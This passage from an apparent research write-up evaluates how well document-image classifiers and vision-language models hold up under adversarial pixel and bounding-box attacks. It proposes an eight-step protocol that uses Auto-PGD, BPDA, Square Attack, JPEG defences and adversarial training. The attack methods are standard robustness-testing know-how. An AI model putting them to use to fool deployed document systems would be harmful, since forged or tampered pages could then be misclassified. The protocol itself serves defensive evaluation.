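Resizing looks like a strong defence for Qwen2.5-VL when the attack isn't designed for it, and a weaker one when the attack is designed for several sizes. An attack designed for one known size would probably regain more of its effectiveness. The same resizing protects InternVL2.5 much less, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

Random controls can also show that optimising an attack adds little. Nguyen Tien and Le (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks*, altered the text, the pixels and the boxes that mark where each word or line is. Their headline result is a 29.18% drop in F1, a standard accuracy measure for extracting information, for LayoutLMv3 on a set of scanned forms. But random shifts of the boxes with the same kinds of edits caused a drop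 of 28.91%, so optimisation added almost nothing in that case. It helped more when they moved only the boxes, causing a drop of 13.32%, compared with 7.94% for random shifts. Someone who only submits a scan can't edit those boxes directly, because the text-recognition software produces them.

*RoDLA* (2024) provides 12 types of non-adversarial perturbation at three levels of severity. It uses them to test models that find the parts of a page, but an evaluator could also apply them to a classifier's input.

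### A corrected protocol

The original question was how often these two networks label a page correctly after someone has tampered with it, and which defences help. An evaluator could answer it today as follows:

1. Train on the corrected labels, with the identification codes removed. Draw 5,000 test pages from the 23,132 that remain after Larson and Leach corrected the labels and removed near-duplicates, and use the same pages for every model. At a robust accuracy of 88%, this cuts the sampling margin from ±2.0 points to ±0.9.
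2. Let the attacker alter the full-size, single-channel scan by at most 1, 2, 5, 8, 16 or 32 whole levels per pixel. Five levels is the closest to the original 0.02, and the larger limits suit high-contrast pages. Add a colour attack only if the real system accepts colour files.
3. Fix the order of processing: decode the file, apply JPEG at a stated quality if the test includes it, shrink the page with a named library, copy the grey channel, and normalise. Measure clean accuracy with and without JPEG.
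4. Compare four versions of each network: ordinary training, ordinary training with JPEG, adversarial training, and adversarial training with JPEG. Fine-tune the JPEG versions on compressed pages, so that unfamiliar compression damage doesn't pass for vulnerability. State the ε, step size and number of steps used in adversarial training.
5. Attack each complete classifier through all its processing steps. Run Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and targeted DLR, using BPDA for JPEG and rounding, then Square Attack. Add images transferred from the other seven versions. Save every attacked page in a lossless format, reload it, and check ε before scoring it.
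6. Run the checks before interpreting any score. One step must not beat 100 steps, 200 steps should add little to 100, and accuracy must fall to zero when ε has no limit. Random changes of the same size serve as a control.
7. Count a page as correct only if it survives every attack at that limit and all smaller ones. Plot the result against ε, publish the outcome for each page, and compare defences with a paired test.
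8. Test visible edits separately, such as stamps, watermarks and erased identification codes, with a limit on the area that the attacker may change. For the erased codes, include a network trained on pages that still have them.

The first run can be much smaller. Attacking 1,000 pages at five levels would show whether JPEG adds anything and whether adversarial training still scores above 80% against stronger attacks.
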